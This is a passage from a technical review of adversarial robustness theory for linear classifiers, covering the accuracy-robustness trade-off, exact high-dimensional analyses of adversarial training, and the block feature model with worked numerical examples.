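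The proof uses a slightly different attacker. Its perturbation is a linear function of the input's deviation from its class mean, and the perturbation's squared length equals ε² only on average. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the difference disappears as the dimension grows. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 16.7 corresponds to a root-mean-square attack length of 0.208. The last row of the table applies the usual ℓ2 attack with that budget.

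| | Standard fit | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned standard deviation, feature 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Learned standard deviation, feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight on feature 2 relative to feature 1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Standard accuracy | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 64.6% | 81.9% |

No linear classifier has a robust accuracy above 82.0% here, so the robust fit is almost optimal, although it fits a likelihood rather than minimising the error rate. Unlike adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks in the 2018 model, it reduces the weight on the weak feature without setting it to zero. An ℓ2 attack can reduce the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₂, and adding a small weight barely changes ‖w‖₂. The same weight adds its full size to the ℓ1 norm, which determines the reduction under ℓ∞ attacks.

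Theorem 3 shows that robust fitting can reduce the largest angle, over all possible means μ, between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector. In the example, the angle falls from 76 to 57 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Tsipras and colleagues' earlier observation that the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people.

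### Reducing a large optimisation problem to a few numbers

With limited data, the learned weights depend on every training example and usually have no formula. In the proportional limit, one can still calculate their errors exactly, often with the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which extends a comparison inequality that Gordon proved in 1988. Ordinary least squares without an attacker is enough to show how the theorem works.

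Suppose there are n examples with y = θ₀·x plus noise of variance σ², and the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables. Let z = θ − θ₀ be the error in the fitted weights θ. Least squares minimises the length of Xz − v, where X is the n × d matrix of inputs and v is the vector of noise values. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with any vector u of length at most 1, so the problem is

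minimise over z the maximum over u of uᵀXz − uᵀv.

The matrix X has nd random entries, but it now appears only in the term uᵀXz. The theorem allows one to replace this term by

‖z‖ gᵀu + ‖u‖ hᵀz,

where g and h are random vectors with n and d independent standard normal entries. Gordon's inequality bounds the optimum of one problem by that of the other in one direction. When the problem is convex in z and concave in u, a bound also holds in the other direction. As n and d grow, the two problems then have the same optimal value, and their solutions z have the same length.

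The replacement problem is much easier. Write a for the length of z. The maximum over u is about √n·√(a² + σ²) + hᵀz, and the best direction for z is opposite to h, which makes the second term about −a√d. Only one unknown remains:

minimise over a: √n·√(a² + σ²) − a√d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a² = σ²/(α − 1) when α = n/d is above 1. The squared error in the weights equals the noise variance at two examples per dimension, is ten times as large at 1.1, and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

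Below α = 1, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. For the shortest one, the error due to noise falls again as the dimension increases. This is an example of double descent, in which the test error of a growing model falls, peaks near the point where the model first becomes able to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

Adversarial training needs more unknowns because the norm of the weights enters the loss of every example. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) reduces the regression problem to a minimax problem in five scalars. The solution has no simple closed form, but a computer can find it quickly because the objective is convex in the variables it is minimised over and concave in those it is maximised over.

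### Linear regression under attack

Javanmard and colleagues use the same data as the example above, with an attacker who may change each input by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. All features have the same variance, so there is only one feature type. The loss is the squared prediction error.

An attacker can always push the prediction further from the true value, which increases the size of the error from |r| to |r| + ε‖θ‖. If r is Gaussian with standard deviation R, the average squared error under attack is

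adversarial risk = R² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖R + ε²‖θ‖²,

and the standard risk is R² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². Shorter weights weaken the attack, but they also move θ away from the true weights θ₀.

With unlimited data, the best compromise shrinks all the true weights by the same factor. When σ² = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and the test budget is 0.5, the true weights have a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Multiplying them by 0.52 raises the standard risk to 1.23 and lowers the adversarial risk to 1.76, the lowest value any linear predictor can reach.

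Regression therefore has a trade-off even with one feature type and unlimited data. This trade-off does not carry over to classification, where rescaling all the weights of a linear classifier changes neither its standard nor its robust error.

Javanmard and colleagues calculated how the training budget affects standard risk when σ² and the average squared true weight are both 1 on their scale. With fewer examples than dimensions (α < 1), a small or moderate training budget lowers standard risk, and the benefit grows as α approaches 1. Above α = 1 the benefit shrinks. At α = 10, standard risk barely changes for small budgets and then rises quickly. This resembles what Tsipras and colleagues found in image networks as they added training images.

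Adversarial training can reach the optimal trade-off, but only with enough data. Javanmard and colleagues prove that, as α grows, adversarial training with a suitable budget attains any point on the optimal curve. Their simulations with 1,000 dimensions agree closely with the theory. Double descent also persists under adversarial training. Its peak is near α = 1 for small budgets and occurs at more parameters per example for larger ones.

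### Gaussian classes under attack

For classification, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi return to two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, and allow attacks in any ℓp norm. Their main results assume independent features of variance 1. The standard and robust accuracies then depend on the learned weights w through their inner product with μ, their length, and their dual norm. They use the comparison method to find the limits of these three quantities.

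The results depend on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly even under the worst attack. If they are, scaling up such a classifier brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient descent then converges in direction to a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the training examples as far as possible from its boundary after allowing for the attack. If the data are not robustly separable, the training problem has a finite solution.

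Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that a sharp threshold in α separates the two cases. Their formula for ℓ2 attacks gives the following thresholds when μ has length 1.

| ℓ2 budget | Examples per dimension at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.72 |

For instance, in high dimension with two training examples per dimension, the training data are almost certainly separable in the ordinary sense but not robustly separable at a budget of 0.5.

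Under ℓ2 attacks, this model has no conflict between standard and robust accuracy. Let V be the length of μ and c the cosine of the angle between w and μ. Then

standard accuracy = Φ(cV) and robust accuracy = Φ(cV − ε).

Standard and robust accuracy both rise with c, so any change in training that improves one improves the other. With V = 1 and ε = 0.5, increasing c from 0.6 to 0.9 raises standard accuracy from 72.6% to 81.6% and robust accuracy from 54.0% to 65.5%.

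In the robustly separable case, adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks does not change the classifier. For weights of length 1, the attack reduces the smallest margin on the training data from m to m − ε, and the same direction maximises both. Outside this case, adversarial training raised standard accuracy at every sample size that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plotted. It helps here only by finding the direction of μ more accurately from limited data. With unlimited data it has no benefit, as Tanner and colleagues prove for a single block in their own model.

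The pattern is different under ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy when the data are robustly separable. Otherwise, standard accuracy first rises with the attack budget and then falls, and the turning point depends on the number of examples per dimension. Attacks in the ℓ1 norm give a similar pattern.

Limited data only partly explains the fall under ℓ∞ attacks. The simulations draw the entries of μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so some features are much more useful than others, even though all have the same noise. The soft-thresholding rule for ℓ∞ attacks therefore drops the features with means closest to zero. With unlimited data and an attack budget of 0.5/√d, the most robust linear classifier has a standard accuracy of 83.0% and a robust accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 84.1% and 72.6% for the most accurate one. So equal noise variances rule out a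 trade-off for ℓ2 attacks but not for ℓ∞ attacks.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formulas allow the training and test budgets to differ, but their plots use the same budget for both, so robust accuracy falls along the curves partly because the test attack gets stronger. They also extend the theorems to features of unequal variance, provided that μ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. If the features are independent, this requires all features whose means differ between the classes to have the same variance. The two-feature example above violates the condition because both of its features carry information and their variances differ by a factor of 100.

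### Labels from a teacher, and the choice of training budget

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) analyse both Gaussian classes and labels from a linear teacher, possibly with noise. They add a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Their theorems cover ℓ∞ attacks on independent features, whose variances may differ, and ℓ2 attacks on correlated features.

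Three numbers again determine the robust error. One is the dual norm of the student's weights. The other two describe the student's score, which on a random input splits into a part that follows the teacher's score and an independent Gaussian part. The comparison method finds all three by solving a problem with eight scalars for ℓ∞ attacks and nine for ℓ2 attacks.

Taheri and colleagues checked the formulas on Gaussian classes with 200 features of equal variance, using the hinge loss and ℓ∞ attacks. Because they varied the training budget ε_t while holding the test budget ε_g fixed, their results show which training budget works best:

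- The best ε_t for robust error was typically larger than ε_g, and it was larger still when there were fewer examples per dimension.
- A small ε_t lowered standard error at moderate sample sizes. With many examples per dimension, a larger ε_t raised standard error.
- With very few examples per dimension, ε_t made no visible difference to standard error.

Training against a stronger attack than expected can therefore make sense when data are scarce. The attacker can exploit errors in the learned weights, and the stronger training attack compensates for them.

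More data reduced both errors in these experiments, and the robust error approached the lowest value that any classifier can reach. For ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian classes with means of length 1, Taheri and colleagues prove that the robust error converges to this optimum for every training budget from 0 to 1, including 0, which is ordinary training. This agrees with the formula in terms of c, since any method that eventually finds the direction of μ maximizes both accuracies.

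Neither classification paper found double descent. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw standard accuracy fall steadily as the number of dimensions per example rose, and Taheri and colleagues saw both errors fall steadily with more data. The regression results had a clear peak, which shows that double descent depends on the loss function as well as the data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi add that a classifier that sees only some of the relevant features can have a peak even without an attacker.

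Taheri and colleagues remark that their method also works for other convex penalties. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues studied such penalties in their 2024 paper on the geometry of regularisation. They derived exact errors for several attack norms and penalties, including norms outside the ℓp family, and examined which penalty suits which attack. They found that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack gets stronger. One possible reason is that penalising the ℓ2 norm of the weights does little to limit their ℓ1 norm, which determines the effect of an ℓ∞ attack.

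### Strong and weak features in ridge regression

The name "strong and weak features model" comes from work without an attacker. In *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020) used it for a regression problem whose inputs vary more in some directions, called strong features, than in others, called weak features. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, favours strong features because a given effect on the prediction requires less weight on them.

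Each group's contribution to the true rule is a separate choice. Richards and colleagues call a problem easy if the true weights are at least as large on the high-variance features as on the low-variance ones, and hard otherwise. They found that the best ridge penalty can be zero for easy problems with enough signal, even though the data are noisy and the fitted model reproduces the training data exactly.

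For example, suppose there are twice as many features as examples, and half of the features have variance 9 while the other half have variance 1. Suppose also that the average squared true weight is nine times as large on the high-variance features. Their formula then implies that adding a small penalty does not help once the squared length of the true weights is at least 4.4 times the noise variance. If the true weights were equally large on both groups, some penalty would always help.

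Low-variance features can also help when they are unrelated to the output. Richards and colleagues added many such features to a regression and tuned their variance. With no ridge penalty, the error approached that of ridge regression on the high-variance features alone with the best penalty, so the added features served the same purpose as the penalty. Unequal variances can also add a peak in the test error where the number of examples equals the number of high-variance features.

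### Feature blocks in classification

d'Ascoli, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *On the interplay between data structure and loss function in classification problems*, cite Richards and colleagues for the name and carry the model over to classification. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariance matrix is diagonal, with one variance for each block of features. The teacher's weights are also random, with their own variance in each block. The label is the sign of the teacher's score, and a fixed share of labels may be flipped at random.

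For two blocks, they made 10% of the features high-variance and gave these features ten times the variance of the rest. They then compared two kinds of teacher with a control in which all features have the same variance:

- In the aligned setting, the variance of the teacher's weights is 100 times as large on the high-variance features as on the others.
- In the misaligned setting, the ratio is 0.01.

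They kept the total variance of the inputs and of the teacher's score the same throughout. The high-variance features account for about 99% of the variance of the teacher's score in the aligned setting and about 1% in the misaligned setting.

The student is a random features model. It passes each input through a layer of random, fixed units and trains only the weights that combine their outputs. The number of trained weights can therefore change while the input dimension stays the same, which is impossible for an ordinary linear classifier. If no labels are flipped, the test error is

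(1/π) arccos(correlation between the student's and the teacher's scores),

so a correlation of 0.9 gives an error of 14.4%. d'Ascoli and colleagues derived the correlation with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not amount to a full mathematical proof. They considered a rigorous proof within reach, and simulations with 100 input dimensions matched the predictions.

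They compared the square loss (the squared difference between score and label) with the logistic loss, using as many examples as input dimensions. With the square loss, the test error peaked where the number of trained weights equals the number of examples, as is typical of double descent. With the logistic loss, there was no peak when all labels were correct and only a small one when some were flipped.

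In the aligned setting, the test error fell earlier as the model grew and ended lower than in the control. Nearly all the relevant information lies in a tenth of the dimensions, so the task behaves like a low-dimensional one. Misalignment generally raised the error, except with the square loss and flipped labels, where large models did better than in the control. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this exception to the effect Richards and colleagues found, in which irrelevant features act like a penalty.

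The logistic loss gained more from alignment than the square loss. In very large models, it did about as well as the square loss or slightly worse when alignment was very low, but outperformed it as alignment increased. As the model grew, the student's scores settled at a finite size with the square loss but kept growing in the teacher's direction with the logistic loss, and they grew fastest in the aligned setting.

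d'Ascoli and colleagues found similar patterns in images. They used two tasks, telling odd from even handwritten digits and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. For each task they reduced the images to their 100 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The leading components are naturally the most relevant to the label, which gives an aligned task. Rescaling the components so that the leading ones varied least produced a misaligned one. Alignment again lowered the error and favoured the logistic loss, and the square loss again had the larger peak.

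None of these results involves robustness, and "strong" here means only high variance. In the misaligned setting, a high-variance feature has almost no influence on the label, so it is not strong in the sense of predicting the label after an attack. A feature that is strong in that sense also doesn't need high variance. In the numerical example of the 2018 model, the strong feature x₁ has variance 1, slightly less than the 1.0009 of each weak feature.

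The two meanings can still coincide when high-variance features also determine the label, because an attack of a given size shifts those features by a smaller fraction of their normal range, as with feature 1 in the two-feature example. Tanner and colleagues call the two-block case of their block feature model the "Strong Weak Feature Model". In the block feature model, each block's exposure to attack is set separately from its variance and its weight in the teacher.

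## Unlimited data: why feature types create the trade-off

With limited data, some of a student's errors come from chance patterns in the training set. In the block feature model, these errors disappear as the number of examples per dimension, α, grows without bound. Any remaining difference between ordinary and adversarial training then comes from the training objective and the structure of the data. Tanner and colleagues prove that no difference remains when all features are of one type.

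The inputs in this model are Gaussian with mean zero, and a linear teacher with random weights supplies the labels, possibly with noise. The student is a linear classifier. In block ℓ, the features have variance ψ_ℓ and the teacher's weights have mean square t_ℓ. The attack and defence matrices are diagonal, with one value for each block. Υ_ℓ, the attack matrix's value, sets the attacker's reach in the block, and Δ_ℓ, the defence matrix's value, sets the reach assumed in training, or level of protection.

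### The student's weights

With unlimited data, the training loss depends on the student's weights θ through only three numbers:

- m = θ₀ᵀΣ_xθ/d, the covariance between the teacher's score and the student's, where θ₀ is the teacher's weight vector and Σ_x the covariance matrix of the data;
- q = θᵀΣ_xθ/d, the variance of the student's score;
- P = θᵀΣ_δθ/d, where Σ_δ is the defence matrix. The attack assumed in training lowers every margin by ε_t√P.

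For fixed q and P, a larger m makes large margins more likely and so lowers the loss. The best student therefore has the largest m that its q and P allow. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, its weights satisfy

(Σ_x + rΣ_δ)θ ∝ Σ_xθ₀

for some number r ≥ 0. In block ℓ this becomes

student's weight ∝ teacher's weight × ψ_ℓ/(ψ_ℓ + rΔ_ℓ).

The constant of proportionality is the same in every block, so it does not affect the student's predictions. Tanner and colleagues derive equations for the errors in the proportional limit, and obtain the same weights by expanding these equations for large α.

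Without adversarial training, r is zero and the student's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's. Increasing the training budget ε_t increases r. If the defence is uniform (Δ = 1 in every block) and r = 1, a feature with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with variance 1/4 keeps only 20%. The low-variance feature loses more because each unit of its weight adds less to the score, while the assumed attack penalises weight on both features equally.

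ε_t has a useful upper limit. If the assumed attack makes the average margin negative for every student, setting all weights to zero gives the lowest loss, by Jensen's inequality, because the loss is convex and decreasing. As ε_t approaches this limit, r grows without bound.

### One block: no lasting effect

With a single block, the factor ψ/(ψ + rΔ) is the same for every feature, so adversarial training changes only the length of the weight vector, which does not affect a linear classifier's answers. This is why, as α grows, the standard and robust errors each approach a value that does not depend on the training budget (Proposition 4.1 of Tanner and colleagues).

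If there is no label noise and the attack is uniform (Υ = 1), the student converges to the teacher's direction. Its standard error is then 0 and its robust error is

2Φ(ε_g/√ψ) − 1.

With a test budget ε_g of 0.2, this is 22% for features with variance 0.5 and 11% for features with variance 2. More data or a different training budget cannot lower it. Tanner and colleagues also prove that in the block feature model the limiting robust error is zero only if there is no label noise and no attack.

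Proposition 4.1 covers every ε_t, but it needs an upper limit. For a uniform defence without label noise, a budget above about 0.80√ψ drives all the weights to zero, so the weight vector has no direction to compare.

They also write that the proposition covers the setting of the 2020 regression analysis by Javanmard and colleagues. It covers that paper's data but not its squared loss, under which the trade-off remains.

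### Two blocks: a worked example

In this example, two blocks of equal size have variances ψ = (4, 1/4) and average squared teacher weights t = (1/4, 4). There is no label noise, the attack is uniform, and ε_g = 0.5.

In each block, the product of ψ and t is 1, so both blocks contribute equally to the teacher's score and are equally useful. The average of y times either block's part of the score is 0.40. An attack aimed only at the first block lowers that block's average by 0.18, to 0.22, while an attack aimed only at the second lowers its average by 0.71, to −0.31. So at this budget the first, high-variance block is strong and the second, low-variance block is weak.

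Because the student's and the teacher's scores are jointly Gaussian and there is no label noise, both errors depend only on two numbers. One is the correlation c between the student's and the teacher's scores. The other is k, the shift that the attack causes, divided by the standard deviation of the student's score. If Z and W are independent standard normal variables, then

robust error = probability that c|Z| + √(1 − c²)·W is less than k.

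Setting k = 0 gives the standard error, arccos(c)/π.

The undefended student has c = 1 and k = 0.73, so its standard error is 0 and its robust error is 53%. Because this student gives every input the same label as the teacher, any attack that changes its output also changes the true label.

A uniform defence with r = 1 multiplies the strong block's weights by 0.8 and the weak block's by 0.2. This gives

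c = (0.8 + 0.2)/√(2(0.8² + 0.2²)) = 0.857

and

k = 0.5 × √((0.25 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/(0.8² + 0.2²)) = 0.343.

The standard error rises to 17% and the robust error falls to 34%. The attack now shifts the score by less than half as much relative to the score's spread, but the student has lost part of the information in the weak block.

| r, uniform defence | Factor on strong block | Factor on weak block | Standard error | Robust error |
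|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 9% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 21% | 34% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from the first moderate reduction in the weak block's weights. Beyond r = 1 the robust error hardly changes, while the standard error keeps rising. No linear classifier has a robust error much below 33% on these data.

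### Which block to protect

The defence can also be uneven across blocks. The table below compares three defences with the same total protection, again for r = 1. Holding r at 1 is only for illustration, because r would differ between defences in an actual training run with a fixed ε_t. Setting Δ to zero in a block is a limiting case, since the model requires positive values.

| Defence (Δ₁, Δ₂) | Factors on the two blocks | Standard error | Robust error, ε_g = 0.5 | Robust error, ε_g = 0.1 |
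|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0% | 53% | 12% |
| Uniform (1, 1) | 0.80 and 0.20 | 17% | 34% | 20% |
| Weak block only (0, 2) | 1 and 0.11 | 21% | 34% | 24% |
| Strong block only (2, 0) | 0.67 and 1 | 6% | 60% | 15% |

Protecting only the strong block is worse than no defence, because the student then relies more on the weak block, which is easier to attack.

The uniform defence and the defence of the weak block are more similar than they appear in the table. With two blocks, only the ratio of the two factors affects the student's predictions. Protecting only the weak block at r = 1 gives exactly the same classifier as the uniform defence at r = 4.6. In this example, each defence would reach the same minimum robust error of about 33% with its best training budget, but the uniform defence does not require knowing which block is weak.

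At ε_g = 0.1 the undefended student is the most robust of the four. An attack of this size on the second block lowers that block's average agreement with the label only from 0.40 to 0.26, so neither block is weak at this attack size. Shrinking the second block's weights then raises standard error by more than it lowers boundary error. The uniform defence with r = 1 is worthwhile only when ε_g exceeds about 0.2.

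Tanner and colleagues compared defences in a similar setting, with both theory and simulations in 1,000 dimensions. Their two blocks had variances in the ratio 25 to 1 and equal teacher weights, and ε_g was 0.2. One defence protected both blocks equally, and the other two protected one block twice as much as the other. With many examples per dimension, they found the following:

- Giving the strong block more protection kept the standard error low but left a high boundary error.
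- The uniform defence had a higher standard error and a lower boundary error, and its robust error was lower overall.
- Giving the weak block more protection moved both errors further in the same directions, with no clear gain in robust error.

In this setting the weak block accounts for only about 4% of the variance of the teacher's score. Even a student that ignored it would have a standard error of only 6%, excluding the effect of label noise. Robustness therefore increases standard error less than in the worked example, where the weak block carries half the information.

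With few examples per dimension, adversarial training had little effect on the errors, except that extra protection for the strong block again raised the boundary error. Tanner and colleagues repeated the comparison with a less computationally demanding form of adversarial training, which finds the attack in a single gradient step. The results were similar, but the three defences differed more, and protecting the weak block gave the lowest robust error when data were plentiful.

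In their abstract, Tanner and colleagues call uniform protection "an inherently effective defence mechanism". The weight formula supports this for a uniform attack, because uniform protection shrinks the weights of low-variance features the most. If the attacker can perturb some blocks more than others, low variance alone is not enough to identify the weak features.

### The signs in Proposition 4.2

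According to Proposition 4.2 of Tanner and colleagues, as printed in the 2024 preprint, moving a small amount of protection from block 2 to block 1 raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error. The proposition assumes that block 1 has the higher variance, the attack is uniform, and Δ₂ψ₁ ≥ Δ₁ψ₂.

The weight formula gives the opposite result when r is held fixed. Protecting block 1 more lowers its factor, and protecting block 2 less raises its factor. Under the stated condition, block 1 starts with the larger factor, so the two factors move closer together. This moves the student's direction towards the teacher's, which lowers the standard error. The student also puts relatively more weight on the weak block, which raises the boundary error.

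The derivatives in the preprint's appendix and the comparison of defences in the main text also have these signs. The main text introduces the proposition as describing a move away from protecting the robust features. The printed signs are correct for such a move, so the error is probably in the sign of the change in protection.

The result applies only while Δ₂ψ₁ ≥ Δ₁ψ₂. In the worked example, moving protection from (1, 1) to (1.88, 0.12) makes Δ proportional to ψ. Both factors are then equal and the student points in the teacher's direction, with a standard error of 0 and a robust error of 53% at ε_g = 0.5. Beyond that point, the student relies too much on the weak block and both errors rise, reaching 6% (standard) and 60% (robust) at (2, 0).

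Tanner and colleagues add a condition under which the change lowers the robust error, and note that it always holds when ε_g is small enough. This also fits the corrected signs. For a small budget, the change in boundary error is roughly proportional to ε_g, while the change in standard error does not depend on ε_g. Moving protection to the strong block therefore reduces standard error by more than it increases boundary error. With the printed signs, the same move would raise the robust error. The printed inequality omits the rates at which the student's alignment and its exposure to attack change, so it cannot give the exact budget at which the effect reverses.

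### Many blocks: power-law spectra

Real images have many levels of variance. Tanner and colleagues imitate this by giving every feature its own block, with the variance of feature i proportional to i^(−β). A larger β makes the variances fall faster, and β = 0 gives a single block. They keep the total variance the same for every β and use uniform teacher weights, attack and defence.

Without adversarial training, β has no effect on either error when data are plentiful. This is because the undefended student's weights point in the same direction as the teacher's, and the size of the attack's shift relative to the student's score depends only on the total variance. For ε_g = 0.2 and no label noise, the robust error is 16% for every β. With adversarial training, the robust and boundary errors fall as β increases.

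In an example with 1,000 features and β = 1.5, the first 10 features carry 78% of the variance of the teacher's score and the first 100 carry 95%. The other 900 carry 5% but account for 90% of the weight vector's squared length, which determines the effect of a uniform attack. A student that used only the first 100 features would have 7% standard error and 10% robust error, while the teacher's weights give 0% and 16%. Adversarial training has a similar but more gradual effect because it shrinks each weight according to the feature's variance.

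### Directions that can be defended without losing accuracy

With unlimited data, a defence leaves standard accuracy unchanged when Σ_δθ₀ is a multiple of Σ_xθ₀, because the student then keeps the teacher's direction. This happens when the defence matrix is proportional to the data's covariance matrix, in which case the defence has no effect on either error. It also happens when the defence protects only directions orthogonal to the teacher, so that Σ_δθ₀ = 0.

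Tanner and colleagues argue that a student can defend against attacks orthogonal to θ₀ without raising its standard error. They split an attack direction into a part along θ₀ and an orthogonal part u. When all features have the same variance, the teacher's score does not depend on the input's component along u. A student can therefore set its weight in that direction to zero without losing information, and attacks along u then have no effect on the student. But it can resist attacks along θ₀ only by reducing its alignment with the teacher, which raises its standard error.

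This defence is useful mainly when data are limited, because with unlimited data the student already has no weight along u. Suppose a student in 1,000 dimensions has a correlation of 0.95 with the teacher, and its error is spread evenly over all orthogonal directions. Its weight along any one of them is about 1% of the length of its weight vector. An attacker who concentrates on that one direction might still move inputs √1,000, or about 32, times as far along it as a uniform attack could. The attack then shifts the score by about 0.31ε_g standard deviations. Setting the weight along that direction to zero removes this shift and leaves the standard error at about 10%.

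When the attacked direction is not exactly orthogonal to the teacher, the weight formula gives the standard error that defending it adds. Suppose that all features have the same variance, there is no label noise, and the attacker can move inputs only along one direction, at an angle a to the teacher. A very strong defence of that direction removes the teacher's component along it from the student's weights. The attack then has no effect, so the robust and standard errors both equal (90° − a)/180°.

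| Angle between attack and teacher | Standard and robust error after a strong defence |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0% |
| 84° | 3.3% |
| 45° | 25% |
| 0° | no usable weights remain |

In 1,000 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is typically within about two degrees of orthogonal to the teacher, so defending against perturbations along it lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. An attack that can use every direction can also perturb inputs along the teacher's own, and any defence against that lowers accuracy.

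The simulation that accompanies this argument does not clearly support it. Tanner and colleagues used 100 examples per dimension and the same matrix for attack and defence. They report that defending against an attack aligned on average with the teacher raised the standard error slightly, while defending against one that was orthogonal on average raised it more, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. The way they built the "orthogonal" attack may explain this. They used a vector orthogonal to the list of the teacher's variances, not to its weights, and then added random noise to the matrix, so the defence could also have affected the teacher's own direction.

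A defender would also need to know the teacher's weights to find the directions orthogonal to them. Tanner and colleagues' equations for the proportional limit do not cover such a defender, because they assume that the attack and defence matrices are independent of the teacher.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

A ridge penalty also shrinks the weights on low-variance features the most. With unlimited data and a uniform defence, it can give the student exactly the same direction as adversarial training. A ridge penalty that grows in proportion to the number of examples multiplies each weight by ψ/(ψ + s) for some constant s, just as adversarial training multiplies it by ψ/(ψ + r). A fixed ridge penalty has no effect in this limit, because the total loss grows with the number of examples and outweighs it.

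With limited data the two methods are no longer equivalent. Tanner and colleagues tested this for a single block, choosing the ridge penalty that minimised the standard error at each sample size, and found that the best standard error still depended on the training budget. If adversarial training only added to the ridge penalty, the tuning could compensate for it, and the best standard error would be the same for every budget.

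The reason is that the assumed attack acts inside the loss. For the logistic loss at a margin v close to zero,

log(1 + e^(−v)) ≈ log 2 − v/2 + v²/8.

If an attack lowers the margin from v to v − s, the loss rises by about s/2 − vs/4 + s²/8. With v = 0.2 and s = 0.5, this gives 0.256, which matches the exact increase to three decimal places. For an example with a margin of 3, the same attack raises the loss by only 0.03. The effective penalty's strength therefore depends on how many examples lie near the boundary or on its wrong side.

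Since the shift s is proportional to √(θᵀΣ_δθ), Tanner and colleagues approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two added penalties:

λ̃₁√(θᵀΣ_δθ) + λ̃₂θᵀΣ_δθ.

The first term is proportional to the length of the weight vector, and the second to the square of that length. Both measure length using the defence matrix, so they penalise the protected directions more. Unlike an ℓ1 penalty, neither favours setting individual weights to zero. Their coefficients depend on the examples whose margins are negative after the assumed attack, so Tanner and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent.

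For a single block, they compared adversarial training with this approximation, with λ̃₁ and λ̃₂ fixed. The errors of both methods changed with sample size in qualitatively similar ways. Close numerical agreement would be surprising, since the true coefficients change as the student learns and its margins change.

### Tests on image data

Tanner and colleagues also looked for weak features in two image datasets. In CIFAR-10 they used classes 1 and 9 (automobiles and trucks). In FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they separated the odd-numbered categories from the even-numbered ones. They converted the images to principal components, which resemble the features in the power-law model, and kept 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for FashionMNIST.

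They first trained a linear classifier without an attack and computed a robustness score for each component. They counted components with scores above a cut-off as robust. They then attacked the same classifier by perturbing all components, only the robust ones, or only the others.

| Components the attacker may change | Robust error, CIFAR-10 | Robust error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard error) | 22.25% | 3.96% |
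| Robust only | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Non-robust only | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| All | 26.45% | 6.35% |

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust components accounted for all 4.2 percentage points of boundary error. On FashionMNIST, attacking them alone produced 2.0 of the 2.4 points.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Tanner and colleagues set the cut-off by hand so that the non-robust components would explain most of the boundary error. The score is also a crude measure of robustness. It subtracts the same amount, the effect of an attack on the whole classifier, from each component's contribution to the margin. It therefore ranks components by how much they contribute, not by how easily an attacker can override each one.

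A second test compared a uniform defence, one proportional to each component's variance, and one inversely proportional to it. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the uniform and inverse defences worked well compared with the proportional one, as their theory would suggest. The standard errors were as follows.

| Defence | Standard error, CIFAR-10 | Standard error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.25% | 3.96% |
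| Proportional to variance | 22.10% | 3.91% |
| Uniform | 19.50% | 3.95% |
| Inverse to variance | 19.65% | 3.92% |

The proportional defence left the standard error almost unchanged on both datasets. This agrees with the weight formula, in which a defence matrix proportional to the data's covariance has no effect.

On CIFAR-10, however, the other two defences lowered the standard error by more than 2.5 percentage points, whereas the theory for unlimited data predicts an increase. The likely reason is a shortage of data. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images in these two classes, or only four per component, and the undefended classifier overfitted them, with an error of 7.5% on the training images and 22.25% on the test images. Shrinking the low-variance components probably reduced this overfitting. On FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 training images, or 120 per component, the choice of defence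 barely changed the standard error.

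## Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

In a teacher-student model, the teacher's rule determines the true label, so no student can do better than one with the teacher's exact weights. Such a student can still have a large robust error, for example 38% under an ℓ2 attack with budget 0.5 when every feature has variance 1 and there is no label noise. In each of these errors, the attack has moved the input across the teacher's boundary, so the student's answer matches the teacher's answer for the new input but not the original label.

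### Restricting the attacker

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that this way of counting creates the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They compare a classifier with a base classifier that represents the truth, such as human vision for photographs. A change to an input counts as adversarial only if the two classifiers agreed beforehand and the change flips the classifier's answer but not the base classifier's. If the base classifier is the Bayes rule, which picks the most probable label for each input, then the Bayes rule minimises any weighted sum of standard error and this restricted adversarial error. This is because it has the lowest possible standard error, and its adversarial error is zero when it is compared with itself.

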